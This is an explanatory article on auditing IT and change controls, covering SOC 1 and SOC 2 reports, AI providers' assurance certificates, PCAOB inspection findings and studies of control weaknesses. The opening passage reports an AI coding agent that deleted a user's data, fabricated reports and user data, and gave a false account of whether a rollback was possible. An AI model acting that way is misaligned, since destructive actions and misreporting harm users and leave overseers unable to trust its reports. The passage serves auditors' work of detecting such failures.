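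Lemkin could see something was wrong because the data had disappeared. He also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, and fabrications like these would be much harder to notice in a company's accounts. If an agent adds 50 false receipts to a database of 60,000, they may go unnoticed until a supplier's statement doesn't match the books.

The agent's messages were unreliable evidence of what had happened. The agent admitted to the deletion in one message but wrote in another that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin later recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. An auditor should give such messages no more weight than an employee's unsupported answer and should look for a database log that the agent can't edit.

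GAO's 2026 manual restricts privileged accounts to "individuals or processes" with a valid business purpose, so auditors can test an agent's access as they test a programmer's. The agent needs its own account, with only the rights its work requires. If it runs under a programmer's login, it can reach everything the programmer can, and the log will record the agent's actions under the programmer's name. The programmer might then truthfully deny using access that the agent had used regularly.

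## Relying on reports about a service provider's changes

The manufacturer pays its 1,000 employees through a payroll bureau. The bureau's software calculates wages, overtime and taxes, and the manufacturer copies the totals into its accounts. The bureau changes this software hundreds of times a year, but the manufacturer's auditor can't test a sample of 25 changes or check who can edit the bureau's database. If every customer's auditor asked to do that, the bureau's staff would have time for little else. So the bureau hires one auditor to test its controls and gives the auditor's report to all its customers.

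The PCAOB's *AS 2601* covers the use of these reports. Under the standard, the bureau is a service organization, and the auditor it hires is the service auditor. An outside firm is a service organization if its services affect how a company starts, records, processes or reports transactions that are significant to the company's financial statements. A bank that only clears checks the company has authorized is not a service organization.

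### Three ways to get evidence

Payroll remains part of the manufacturer's internal control even though the bureau does the work. Under AS 2201, the auditor has to understand the relevant controls at the bureau and the manufacturer's own controls over the bureau. The auditor then needs evidence that the important ones work, and the PCAOB offers three ways to get it:

- test the manufacturer's own checks on the bureau's work
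- obtain a service auditor's report that includes tests of whether the bureau's controls worked
- go to the bureau and test the controls there

Sometimes the manufacturer's own checks are enough. If its payroll department recalculates the pay of 20 employees after every pay run, the auditor can test that control without knowing anything about the bureau's programmers. The recalculations are also direct evidence about the version the bureau was running that week, but they will miss an error in night-shift overtime if none of the 20 employees worked nights.

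The manufacturer can do this because it supplies the hours and knows the pay rates. The PCAOB warns that if a provider starts transactions as well as processing them, it may not be practicable for the customer to have effective controls of its own. The auditor then has to rely much more on the provider's controls.

### Reports on design and reports on operation

In the United States, a SOC 1 (System and Organization Controls) report is a service auditor's report on controls that matter to customers' financial statements. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the provider described its controls fairly, designed them suitably and had them in place on a given date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period. Auditors elsewhere issue similar reports under an international standard, ISAE 3402. For example, All for One's *ISAE3402 Type II audit report available*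 announces a KPMG report on the IT company's controls from November 2025 to April 2026.

Suppose the payroll bureau's procedures require a tester to run 300 sample payslips before each release. For a Type 1 report, the service auditor can read the procedure, talk to the testers and confirm that the 300 payslips exist. If the testers then skip the payslip test for 80 of the next 100 releases, the report will be just as favorable, because nobody checked any releases. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors use a Type 1 report to help plan the audit, but not as evidence that controls worked.

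With a Type 2 report, the auditor compares the period the tests covered with the client's year, and checks which applications and controls the service auditor tested and what the results were. The PCAOB says the tests should ordinarily cover at least six months. The auditor needs to read the scope carefully because the provider's management chooses which applications and control objectives the tests cover. The bureau's report might cover its main payroll program but leave out the pension module that the manufacturer also uses.

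The manufacturer's auditor also has to ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. The manufacturer's auditor remains fully responsible for the audit when using a Type 2 report, and may not refer to the report in either opinion.

### What a real report shows about changes

Most SOC 1 reports go only to customers and their auditors, but some US government providers publish theirs. Treasury OIG's *Report on the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's Description of its Administrative* (2025) contains KPMG's Type 2 report on the Administrative Resource Center (ARC), a Treasury unit that handles accounting, purchasing and personnel work for other federal agencies. KPMG's report covers July 2024 to June 2025, and its opinion was favorable.

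One of ARC's 22 control objectives is that staff authorize, test, approve and document changes to applications. The report describes each control under this objective, KPMG's test of it and the result. ARC's staff test and approve changes to its Oracle accounting software, and database administrators at Oracle install them. KPMG inspected tickets for "a selection of changes" and found no exceptions (deviations).

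KPMG doesn't say how many changes it selected for that test, or how many there were in total. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 18* requires disclosing the sample size only when the service auditor finds relevant exceptions, and never requires disclosing the population size. This makes a clean result hard to interpret. At 90 percent confidence, a clean sample of five changes is consistent with a deviation rate of up to 37 percent, compared with 5 percent for a sample of 45. A customer's auditor who needs these numbers can ask for them, since the PCAOB suggests discussing the work with the service auditor or reviewing its documentation.

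For emergency changes, ARC requires an on-call manager's verbal approval and a written record by the next business day. KPMG checked whether an application administrator had approved the selected changes in the ticket system by then, and found no exceptions. This is reasonable evidence that ARC documents emergency changes on time, but it doesn't show that a manager approved them before they went live.

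The one exception for changes was in oneARC, a system for tracking customers' requests. ARC couldn't show KPMG that staff had approved the 15 selected changes before installing them, because the approvals had no timestamps. An auditor who read only the favorable opinion at the front of the report would miss this exception. How much it matters to an agency depends on what the agency uses oneARC for.

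KPMG was also "unable to conclude" on the release controls for two timekeeping programs, webTA and GovTA, because ARC installed no new releases of either during the year. This is hardly a problem for that year, since the absence of new releases supports relying on a test of webTA's calculations from the year before. But when the next release arrives, there will be no recent evidence that ARC's process for testing it works.

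### When the opinion is qualified

A service auditor who finds a serious problem qualifies the opinion, which means approving the controls except for that problem. The PCAOB's sample wording for a qualified opinion describes a provider whose program changes have no independent review and no required tests.

Such problems are fairly common. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) counted between 25 and 30 SOC 1 reports a year on Defense Department providers for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Opinions that weren't clean resulted mainly from weaknesses in access, change management, segregation of duties and transaction processing. For fiscal 2006, USDA OIG's *Office of the Chief Financial Officer/National Finance Center General Controls Review* qualified its opinion on the National Finance Center, a federal payroll bureau, partly because the bureau's controls over application changes hadn't worked.

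DFAS, the Defense Department's accounting and payroll provider, points out that auditors can still rely on its qualified military pay report for the controls that achieved their objectives. How far they can do so depends on which control failed. A successful test of overtime calculations is still useful if the failed control was over backups, but if change management for the pay program failed, the test is much weaker evidence about the months before and after it.

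### What the report leaves to the customer

Providers design their systems assuming that customers will do certain things themselves. SOC 1 reports list these as complementary user-entity controls. Treasury OIG's report on ARC has more than two pages of them. For instance, customer agencies should tell ARC promptly when employees leave, review lists of people with access, and check ARC's financial reports to confirm that payroll payments are complete and accurate.

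KPMG's opinion holds only if the agencies do these things. KPMG didn't test whether they do, so each agency's auditor has to. DoD OIG's *Management Advisory* (2024) assessed whether Defense Department organizations had put their customer controls in place, as part of a review that called for improvements in how the department plans and uses SOC 1 reports.

The ARC report lists no customer controls under application changes, but customers may still need some, because many providers let them alter their own settings. If the manufacturer's payroll manager can change the overtime rate from 1.5 to 2 on the bureau's website, the bureau's change process won't stop her from doing it by mistake. The manufacturer needs its own approval and test for that edit, and its auditor needs to check both.

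### What the report leaves to other suppliers

Service providers have suppliers of their own, and the PCAOB allows a report to cover these suppliers in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the service auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the supplier does but excludes its controls from the examination.

ARC's report carves out the controls of its suppliers, including Oracle, which runs the servers and databases for ARC's accounting software. The report assumes that Oracle properly authorizes its own code, configuration changes and patches, and that they work as specified. KPMG tested ARC's part of the change process but not Oracle's.

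Payroll involves more service providers. ARC sends many personnel actions to the National Finance Center, whose controls over program changes are also outside KPMG's examination. The center has its own SOC 1 Type 2 report, and according to USDA OIG the one for October 2024 to June 2025 had a clean opinion. But the center carves out the Agriculture Department office that hosts its payroll applications, and that office has a third report. An auditor may need all three reports to cover one payslip, and should check that their periods overlap, because the center's period begins three months after ARC's.

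### A major release after the report ends

Suppose the payroll bureau's latest Type 2 report covers October 1 to September 30. The manufacturer's year ends on December 31, so the report covers the first nine months of that year. On November 15 the bureau replaces Version 7 of its payroll program with Version 8, which has new code for overtime and unused vacation.

The next report will cover November but will come too late. KPMG signed its report on ARC almost five months after the period ended. If the bureau's auditor takes as long, the manufacturer will get the next report more than a year after its own year-end.

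Providers often cover the time since a report period ended with a bridge letter. TouchNet (2025), which handles payments for colleges, wrote in October that it had made no material changes to relevant operating policies or procedures since its report period ended in April. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service (2025) wrote in February that, to the best of its knowledge, there had been no material adverse changes to ARC's controls through the previous December 31, six months after the report period ended. It added that the letter was no substitute for the report.

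A bridge letter is a statement by the provider's management, with no new tests by an auditor. It covers the provider's controls but not its software. The payroll bureau replaced its whole payroll program, but it approved and tested Version 8 using the same procedures as for every earlier release, so it could truthfully write that its controls hadn't changed. The manufacturer's auditor needs to ask about changes to both the controls and the software.

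The PCAOB requires extra work when a significant time has passed since the tests, but it doesn't specify how long. The auditor first asks the manufacturer's managers whether they have seen notices from the bureau, new staff there, different reports or data, a revised contract, or processing mistakes. The payroll manager has an October email announcing Version 8.

The auditor then decides whether to get more evidence, considering the length of the gap, the importance of the service, any known errors, and the changes in the bureau's controls. Payroll costs $1.2 million a week, and Version 8 handles six pay runs before year-end, or $7.2 million. If the auditor considers $3 million material, an error in these wages would have to exceed 40 percent to be material, and employees would notice an error that large. Vacation pay is a bigger worry. Version 8 calculates the entire $9 million that the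 manufacturer owes employees for unused vacation on December 31. An error of one third would be material, and employees who haven't taken their vacation may not notice it.

The PCAOB lists four kinds of additional procedures. For Version 8, they might look like this:

| Procedure | What the auditor might get |
|---|---|
| Evaluate what the client's managers did | The payroll department's comparison of one pay run on both versions |
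| Contact the provider through the client | The bureau's test results, approvals and list of known faults for Version 8 |
| Ask for a service auditor to do specific work | An independent check of the Version 8 release, or of the vacation calculation |
| Visit the provider | The auditor's own tests of the release and of who could alter it |

I would start with the payroll department's comparison. If it covered wages but not vacation, the auditor could recalculate the vacation owed to 40 employees from the manufacturer's attendance records, including some who joined during the year and some who carried vacation days over. This would take perhaps a day and would test the new version directly.

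### Why a SOC 2 report answers a different question

A provider may offer a SOC 2 report instead of a SOC 1 report. A SOC 1 report covers whether controls achieve objectives relevant to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers whether controls meet the provider's commitments to its customers and its system requirements, based on the AICPA's criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Providers choose which of these five categories to include.

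The payroll bureau might promise to encrypt data and keep its website running 99.9 percent of the time. It could keep both promises and get a clean SOC 2 report on security and availability, but still calculate employees' vacation incorrectly.

A SOC 2 report can still help, because its security criteria cover access and program changes. If the service auditor tested changes to the same payroll program, a financial auditor may be able to use those results. But the tests may cover different systems or too short a period. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024) covers only three months, half the usual minimum for a report that financial auditors rely on. It covers security, confidentiality and availability, but not processing integrity, which is the category closest to what financial auditors need because it concerns whether processing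 is complete and accurate.

### What AI providers' reports cover

Suppose the manufacturer starts using an AI model to read suppliers' invoices and assign each one to an account. The manufacturer's auditor would want to know whether the model still assigns a machine and a box of screws to different accounts after the provider updates it, especially since providers don't always announce updates.

AI providers' reports are mostly about security. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of its business products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The examination covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026, a period long enough to be useful to an auditor. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status*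 (2026) defines the scope by product, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or the API Platform. It lists neither model snapshots (fixed versions of a model) nor a SOC 1 report.

Anthropic also lists SOC 2 reports of both types for its commercial products, but no SOC 1 report. *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from the Texas program for approving cloud services (TX-RAMP), describes Claude for Enterprise as running in a production environment that has undergone a SOC 2 Type II assessment. The assessment is evidence about the environment around the model. The model could still assign half the invoices to the wrong account without breaching any commitment on security or confidentiality.

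Both companies also have certificates under ISO 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, and these come closer to covering model behavior. OpenAI's covers its AI products and models. Anthropic (2025) says its certificate, issued by Schellman, validates a framework that includes testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended. But an ISO 42001 certificate applies to a management system, so a customer can learn from it that the company has a process for testing its models, but not how accurately the latest snapshot reads invoices.

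OpenAI describes its benchmarks and adversarial tests in a different part of the page from its certifications, and Anthropic lists pre-deployment testing and external certifications as separate commitments. Judging by these descriptions, the SOC 2 reports do not cover model behavior, and the ISO 42001 certificates cover it only indirectly.

The manufacturer, as a customer, can request the SOC 2 report and look at which changes the service auditor sampled. If the sample covered only changes to servers, login pages and billing, the report is no evidence about model updates. If it included new snapshots, system prompts (the provider's standing instructions to the model) or filters, the manufacturer's auditor can see who had to approve them and whether anyone tested them first. The manufacturer's auditor would still need to run some invoices through the current version to check whether it assigns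 them to the right accounts.

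## What inspectors find in auditors' work on IT controls

The PCAOB checks auditors' work by reading their files after an audit. In October 2013 its staff issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, a warning about poor audits of internal control. The law firm Davis Polk's summary of the alert, *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits*, reports that inspectors had found every year since 2010 that about 15 percent of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the opinion on internal control. Another 16 percent had other deficiencies.

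The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing* (2014) listed information technology (IT) among the alert's topics. More than 11 years later, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still had a heading for IT among the common faults in audits of internal control.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 companies, and other firms at least once every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which together audit about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. The firms have no say in which audits are reviewed. At each firm, the PCAOB chose 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging problems accounted for the other four.

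Inspectors choose only a few areas of an audit to review, such as revenue or inventory. They read the auditor's working papers and interview the team. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm can reply. The PCAOB then decides whether to publish the finding.

Part I.A of an inspection report contains the most serious findings about individual audits. It covers audits in which the PCAOB believes the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence when it signed its opinion on the financial statements, internal control, or both.

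An audit can appear in Part I.A even if the accounts were correct. Suppose the manufacturer's auditor relied on the three-way match all year but checked the 25 change files only for signatures. The match may have worked perfectly and every supplier balance may be correct, but the auditor didn't have good enough grounds for saying so.

According to the PCAOB, inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts were wrong because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. For the same reason, it is hard for them to tell whether the company's change controls worked, but they can judge whether the auditor tested those controls properly.

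The PCAOB also warns that the audits it picks aren't a representative sample. Across all firms in 2024, its staff expected about 37 percent of the audits picked for risk to appear in Part I.A, compared with 19 percent of those picked at random. Applying the higher figure to all audits would make auditors look much worse than they are. But in 2023 the figures were 40 and 39 percent, so there is no standard correction for risk-based selection. Even in a randomly chosen audit, inspectors generally look at the areas they consider riskiest.

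### Testing the approval without looking at the review

In *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), the PCAOB reviewed KPMG's audit of an industrial company identified only as Issuer F. The company used an IT system to start, process and record transactions in long-lived assets, such as buildings and machines. KPMG tested the control that required staff to test and approve changes to this system before they went live. The PCAOB found that KPMG hadn't evaluated what the person responsible for the control did to make sure the changes had been properly tested and approved.

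KPMG had also tested an automated purchasing control that used data from the same system. The PCAOB judged that test insufficient too, but the only reason it gave was the weak test of the change control, so KPMG may have tested the automated control itself carefully. The AUASB staff warned that a problem with one general control can undermine everything that depends on it. In this case, the problem was in KPMG's test of the control. The findings affected only the audit of internal control, not the audit of the financial statements.

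Inspectors often find that an auditor checked that a review took place but not what the reviewer did. The PCAOB made this criticism of three of the eight KPMG audits in Part I.A. Most of these reviews did not concern software, but the same problem applies to change management. A tester's signature on a change form, like a manager's signature on a cost report, doesn't show what the reviewer did.

Issuer C, a communications company, uploaded data on customers' usage into one of its systems and later extracted some of it to help calculate how quickly to write off certain costs. KPMG chose to test automated controls over the upload and the extraction, but it didn't test how the company had configured or programmed them, or do anything else that would have shown they were working. Checking that one batch of data arrived intact, for example, wouldn't show that the control would stop a damaged batch.

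### Relying on reports without testing them

Many manual controls depend on a report from a computer system. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager reviews a monthly list of invoices that exceeded the agreed price. If the program that produces the list leaves out one warehouse, the manager can check every line and still miss that warehouse's overcharges. An auditor who tests only the manager's review will miss them too.

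The PCAOB staff's example of an IT fault in 2024 was an audit team that tested a control that used system reports but didn't test any controls over whether the reports were accurate and complete. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), EY had failed to properly test controls over the accuracy and completeness of data or reports in 10 of its 18 Part I.A audits the year before.

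The audit of Issuer F shows a less obvious version of the mistake. The company's managers used reports to compare spending on long-lived assets with the budget. KPMG chose a change management control meant to keep these reports accurate and complete, but relied on inquiry alone to establish whether the control applied to them. If an accountant had built one of the reports outside the normal process, the control could have worked perfectly without covering that report.

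### Access, timing and known weaknesses

Issuer B, a financial company, looked after its customers' assets and needed passwords stored on mobile devices to access those assets. It also held recovery information in case the devices failed. KPMG tested a control over access to this information, but didn't evaluate how the reviewers decided whether each person's access was reasonable, including its duration. KPMG also didn't test any controls over the reports the reviewers used.

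After the end of the year, KPMG tested another of Issuer B's controls, which covered transactions made with the devices. KPMG did nothing to establish that the control hadn't changed since year-end. A test in February may be of a later version than the one in use on December 31.

More often, auditors fail to check whether an earlier test result still holds later in the year. PCAOB staff describe a team that tested a control partway through the year and did no work on the remaining months, not even asking whether anything had changed. Failure to update earlier tests was already listed as a problem in 2013.

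Sometimes the auditor finds a weakness but dismisses it too easily. In an example from the 2024 inspections, an audit team identified deficient controls and accepted other controls as compensating for them. The team didn't notice that the compensating controls failed to cover all the risks of inaccurate and unauthorized sales orders and prices.

An auditor could easily do the same with developer access. Suppose the manufacturer's auditor learns that a programmer can write to production, but accepts the monthly reconciliation of large suppliers' statements as a compensating control. The programmer could still send money to a cousin's company that is too small to be included in the reconciliation.

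These mistakes can also weaken the audit of the accounts. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports one audit from 2025 and two from 2024 in which Deloitte had too little evidence about the accounts because it had relied too heavily on controls it had not tested adequately.

### Are IT-related faults becoming more common?

In *PCAOB inspections*, Mascha, Lamboy-Ruiz and Janvrin (2018) used text analysis to sort the control faults in inspection reports from 2010 to 2015. They found significantly more faults in the auditing of application-level controls than in the auditing of entity-level controls, among which they counted IT general controls. The number of entity-level faults stayed nearly steady over the period.

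Jang, Kim and Gao (2025), in *Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation?*, analyzed the reports for 2019 to 2024. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of their paper, the share of Big Four audits with IT-related deficiencies rose from 6.78 percent in 2019 to 11.74 percent in 2023, then fell in 2024. The rates for other firms were consistently higher and peaked at 17.42 percent in 2022.

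The 2023 inspections of the Big Four covered 230 audits, so 11.74 percent is 27 audits. If the 2019 inspections covered about as many, that year's rate would correspond to about 16 audits. An increase of 11 audits is small, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size a little less than one time in ten.

The figures also cover more than general controls, because Jang and colleagues counted failures to test automated controls, system-generated data and the controls of service organizations. The same total might therefore include an auditor who did not test a payroll bureau's report and one who did not test program changes. The 11.74 percent is best read as an upper limit on how often inspectors reported problems with general controls at these firms.

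Other audit faults became more common at the same time as IT-related ones. Ho (2025), in *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*, reports that the Part I.A rate for all inspected firms rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. IT-related faults may have risen and fallen for the same reasons as the rest. It may also be true that auditors are struggling to catch up with complex technology, as the association's summary suggests.

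The number of findings also depends on where inspectors look. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* recounts that the PCAOB at one point directed its inspectors to focus on whether firms had enough evidence for their internal control opinions. If inspectors spend more time on a subject, they will probably find more problems there, even if auditors' work hasn't changed.

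### The 2025 results

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection reports for the six largest US firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compared them with the two previous years:

| Firm | Audits in Part I.A, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
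| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year. Findings about internal control fell faster. In Part I.A of the four firms' reports, the PCAOB cited AS 2201, its standard for auditing internal control, 105 times for 2024 and 27 times for 2025. EY's citations fell from 54 to 4. In 2023 and 2024, the faults found in EY's revenue audits included its tests of controls over IT systems, but its only revenue finding for 2025 was about sales incentives.

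EY told Accounting Today that its results came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including more use of AI. The investment may well have helped, though a firm has an incentive to credit its own spending. A firm can also improve its inspection results by documenting its work more fully, since inspectors judge the evidence in the file.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, is skeptical of the Big Four's improved inspection results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds that random variation explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000. An ordinary statistical comparison of 50 deficient audits out of 255 with 20 out of 256 gives odds of the same order. So something probably did change, but the calculation can't identify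 what.

Kramer suspects the inspections became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge findings in a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it, and then ask the SEC to review them. In 2025 all four reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates ran from May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG to July 22 for EY. Kramer thinks the delay may mean some firms persuaded the board, or less likely the SEC, to remove findings. He admits that this involves "piling one speculation on top of another".

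One possibility is that the PCAOB simply picked easier audits. The overall mix of risk-based and random picks hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but inspectors could have chosen less difficult audits within the risk-based group. The four firms' reports make it possible to check this by separating the risk-based picks from the rest:

| How the PCAOB chose the Big Four audit | In Part I.A, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
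|---|---|---|---|
| For its risk | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| At random or by the special team | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The rate fell in the other group as well as the risk-based group, although the numbers are small. Easier selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, because choosing easier audits for the risk-based group should have left the other group's rate about the same. Better auditing and more lenient inspectors would each lower both rates, so this comparison can't distinguish between them.

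The timing is some evidence against Kramer's theory. In September 2025, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said preliminary results for the six firms already showed lower Part I.A rates than in 2024. He credited the firms' efforts over several years, as Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reported. The new board members took office the following February, so they can't have caused that early decline. They could still have removed more findings later.

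Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would show whether anyone removed findings. The drafts are confidential, but Kramer points out that the firms may discuss them with their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit. Congress could also ask for them.

Future results may be harder to compare with these because the PCAOB's new board plans to focus on firms' systems of quality control instead of faults in particular audits. This is much like testing change management instead of each version of a program. If the PCAOB publishes fewer individual cases, outsiders will find it harder to learn about mistakes like those at Issuer F.

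### One restatement in 312 audits

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditors of public companies, argues in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that people read too much into deficiency rates. It says that findings rarely mean the accounts were wrong, and that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published.

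The six largest firms did the 312 audits, and 273 of these had no Part I.A deficiency. The other 39 are a better base for measuring how often a serious finding goes with wrong accounts, and the rate is then one in 39, which is still low.

The only restatement in the Big Four's 2025 inspection reports involved a PwC client that had wrongly classified convertible debt as a long-term liability. The error had nothing to do with software. Inspection may not have caused the restatement, since in *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) the PCAOB describes the company's correction as unrelated to its review.

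A low number of restatements is weak evidence that the accounts were right. Someone has to find an error before the company can correct it, and inspectors usually can't check the company's books. If an auditor never tested whether a report was complete, and nobody tested it later, any transactions missing from it could go undetected.

Restatements also don't capture auditors' mistakes about internal control. After the PCAOB's 2023 inspections, EY changed its opinion on two companies' internal control to adverse, meaning that the controls were not effective, and PwC did the same for one company. The 2024 inspections led EY to add material weaknesses to its reports on two companies. A wrong opinion about a company's controls over software changes matters to anyone relying on those controls, even if that year's accounts are correct.

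## Statistical studies of IT control weaknesses and misstatements

If IT general controls work as auditors expect, companies with weak ones should have more errors in their accounts. Researchers have been able to check this since 2004, when Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began requiring larger US listed companies to disclose their material weaknesses every year.

In most of the studies, researchers use companies' disclosures to sort them into those with an IT-related material weakness, those with only other weaknesses, and those with none. They then compare the groups on some measure of accuracy, such as the number of misstated accounts or later corrections. Many of the studies use a regression to adjust for differences in size, profitability and other characteristics.

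In studies of misstatements, companies with IT control weaknesses usually do worst. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference is due to IT, let alone to change management.

### What companies disclose

*IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control* (Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich, 2007) classified 254 IT weaknesses at 109 companies, mostly from 2004 reports. Access controls accounted for 72 of them and change management for 32. Documentation, spreadsheets, disaster recovery, segregation of duties and application controls together accounted for 71, and the other 79 fit none of these categories.

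In many of the change management disclosures, companies reported only that their controls over changes were weak. Those that gave details mostly mentioned authorization and testing. An outsider can't tell from these disclosures how many changes a company failed to test.

Only some of the weaknesses had led to errors. Computer Network Technology and Warwick Valley, a telephone company, both count as having an IT weakness. At Computer Network Technology, poor access controls let staff make wrong inventory entries, which contributed to material misstatements. At Warwick Valley, the ledger program let users post entries to closed periods, but this had not led to any audit adjustments.

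### The main results

Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, studied 490 companies that reported material weaknesses in the first year of SOX 404 reporting. They sorted the weaknesses by COSO's five components of control and by whether they involved IT. Companies with IT-related weaknesses reported more material weaknesses and more misstatements than companies with only non-IT weaknesses. Companies with more weak components also had more misstated accounts.

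Every company in this sample had at least one material weakness, so the result can't show how a company with sound IT controls would have done.

Klamm and Watson then worked with Kevin Kobelsky on *Determinants of the Persistence of Internal Control Weaknesses* (2012). According to NDSU, where Klamm taught, they examined how far IT and other weaknesses affect the reporting of weaknesses in later years. In their literature review *IT does matter* (2018), Kim, Richardson and Watson concluded that IT weaknesses take longer to fix than others. They also found that IT weaknesses are associated with more restatements later, less accurate forecasts and lower earnings quality, meaning that reported profits are a poorer guide to the business's performance.

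Researchers often judge earnings quality by accruals, which are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash moves. The evidence linking accruals to control weaknesses in general is mixed. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) report that one team found worse accruals at companies with weak controls and attributed them more to errors than to deliberate manipulation, while another team found no link for weaknesses disclosed under Section 404.

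Li, Peters and colleagues (2010), in *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems*, studied managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. They reasoned that managers forecast from company records, so bad records should lead to bad forecasts. Their sample had 3,025 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2004 to 2006. Only 40 had an IT weakness, and another 277 had only other weaknesses.

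They measured the gap between forecast and actual earnings as a fraction of the stock price. For a company with a $50 share, the average errors would be:

| Group | Average forecast error | On a $50 share | Extra error after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material weakness | 0.9% | $0.45 | (comparison group) |
| Other weaknesses only | 1.6% | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| IT weakness | 4.1% | $2.05 | $1.25 |

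The adjusted effect of an IT weakness on forecast accuracy is about six times that of other weaknesses, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a missed forecast is not a misstatement, since a company with accurate books can still fail to predict the loss of its biggest customer.

The measure is also flawed because it includes actual earnings. For example, a company might discover in November that its inventory program has been counting returned goods twice, write off the excess, miss its forecast and disclose the weakness. The data would then show an IT weakness and a large forecast error even if the managers' forecasting was otherwise fine.

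### Companies that are weak in everything

The companies that Hermanson and colleagues studied averaged 4.75 material weaknesses, 2.33 of them in IT. The typical company was fairly small and losing money. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, likewise found that companies disclosing weaknesses tended to be smaller, more complex and less profitable.

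Suppose a struggling company lays off half its accountants and two of its three software testers. Programmers stop having their changes tested, and the remaining accountants badly underestimate how many customers won't pay. A researcher would record both an IT weakness and a misstated account, even though every program worked.

In KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026), 58 percent of the companies that disclosed weaknesses in 2025 cited IT issues and 73 percent cited a lack of accounting staff or expertise, so at least 31 percent cited both.

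Li and colleagues had to adjust for many differences between companies with IT control weaknesses and those without any control weaknesses. The Big Four audited 93 percent of the companies without weaknesses but only 55 percent of those with IT weaknesses. About 8 percent of the first group made a loss, compared with 37.5 percent of the second. The adjustments reduced the gap in forecast errors between these groups by about a fifth, from 3.2 to 2.5 percent of the stock price. Most of the gap remained, but some of it could reflect overworked finance departments or careless finance managers, which the researchers couldn't measure.

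Comparing a company with itself over time removes some of these differences. Li and colleagues did this with 1,444 observations. When a company went from having no IT weakness to having one, its forecast error grew by 3.1 percent of the stock price more than at companies with no IT weakness in either year. When a company fixed its IT weakness, the error shrank by only 0.7 percent, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

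Both results are in the expected direction, which is better evidence than the comparison between companies. Still, if the IT controls were the main cause, fixing them should have undone more of the damage. A company can also develop an IT weakness in the same year that it buys a competitor, loses its finance chief or replaces its accounting system, and any of these could make a forecast less accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the groups of companies whose IT controls improved or got worse were quite small.

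Myllymäki (2014), in *The Persistence in the Association between Section 404 Material Weaknesses*, found that companies with a history of material weaknesses remained more likely to misstate their accounts later. These companies may have repaired the controls badly, or the weaknesses may have been symptoms of another problem that they didn't fix.

### Weaknesses found because of a misstatement

Donelson and colleagues call part of the link between control weaknesses and misstatements "mechanical". When a company corrects its published accounts, its auditor routinely amends the report on internal control, because a material error is a sign that the controls failed. Donelson and colleagues cite a count in which 88 percent of restatements involving fraud came before the company disclosed a material weakness.

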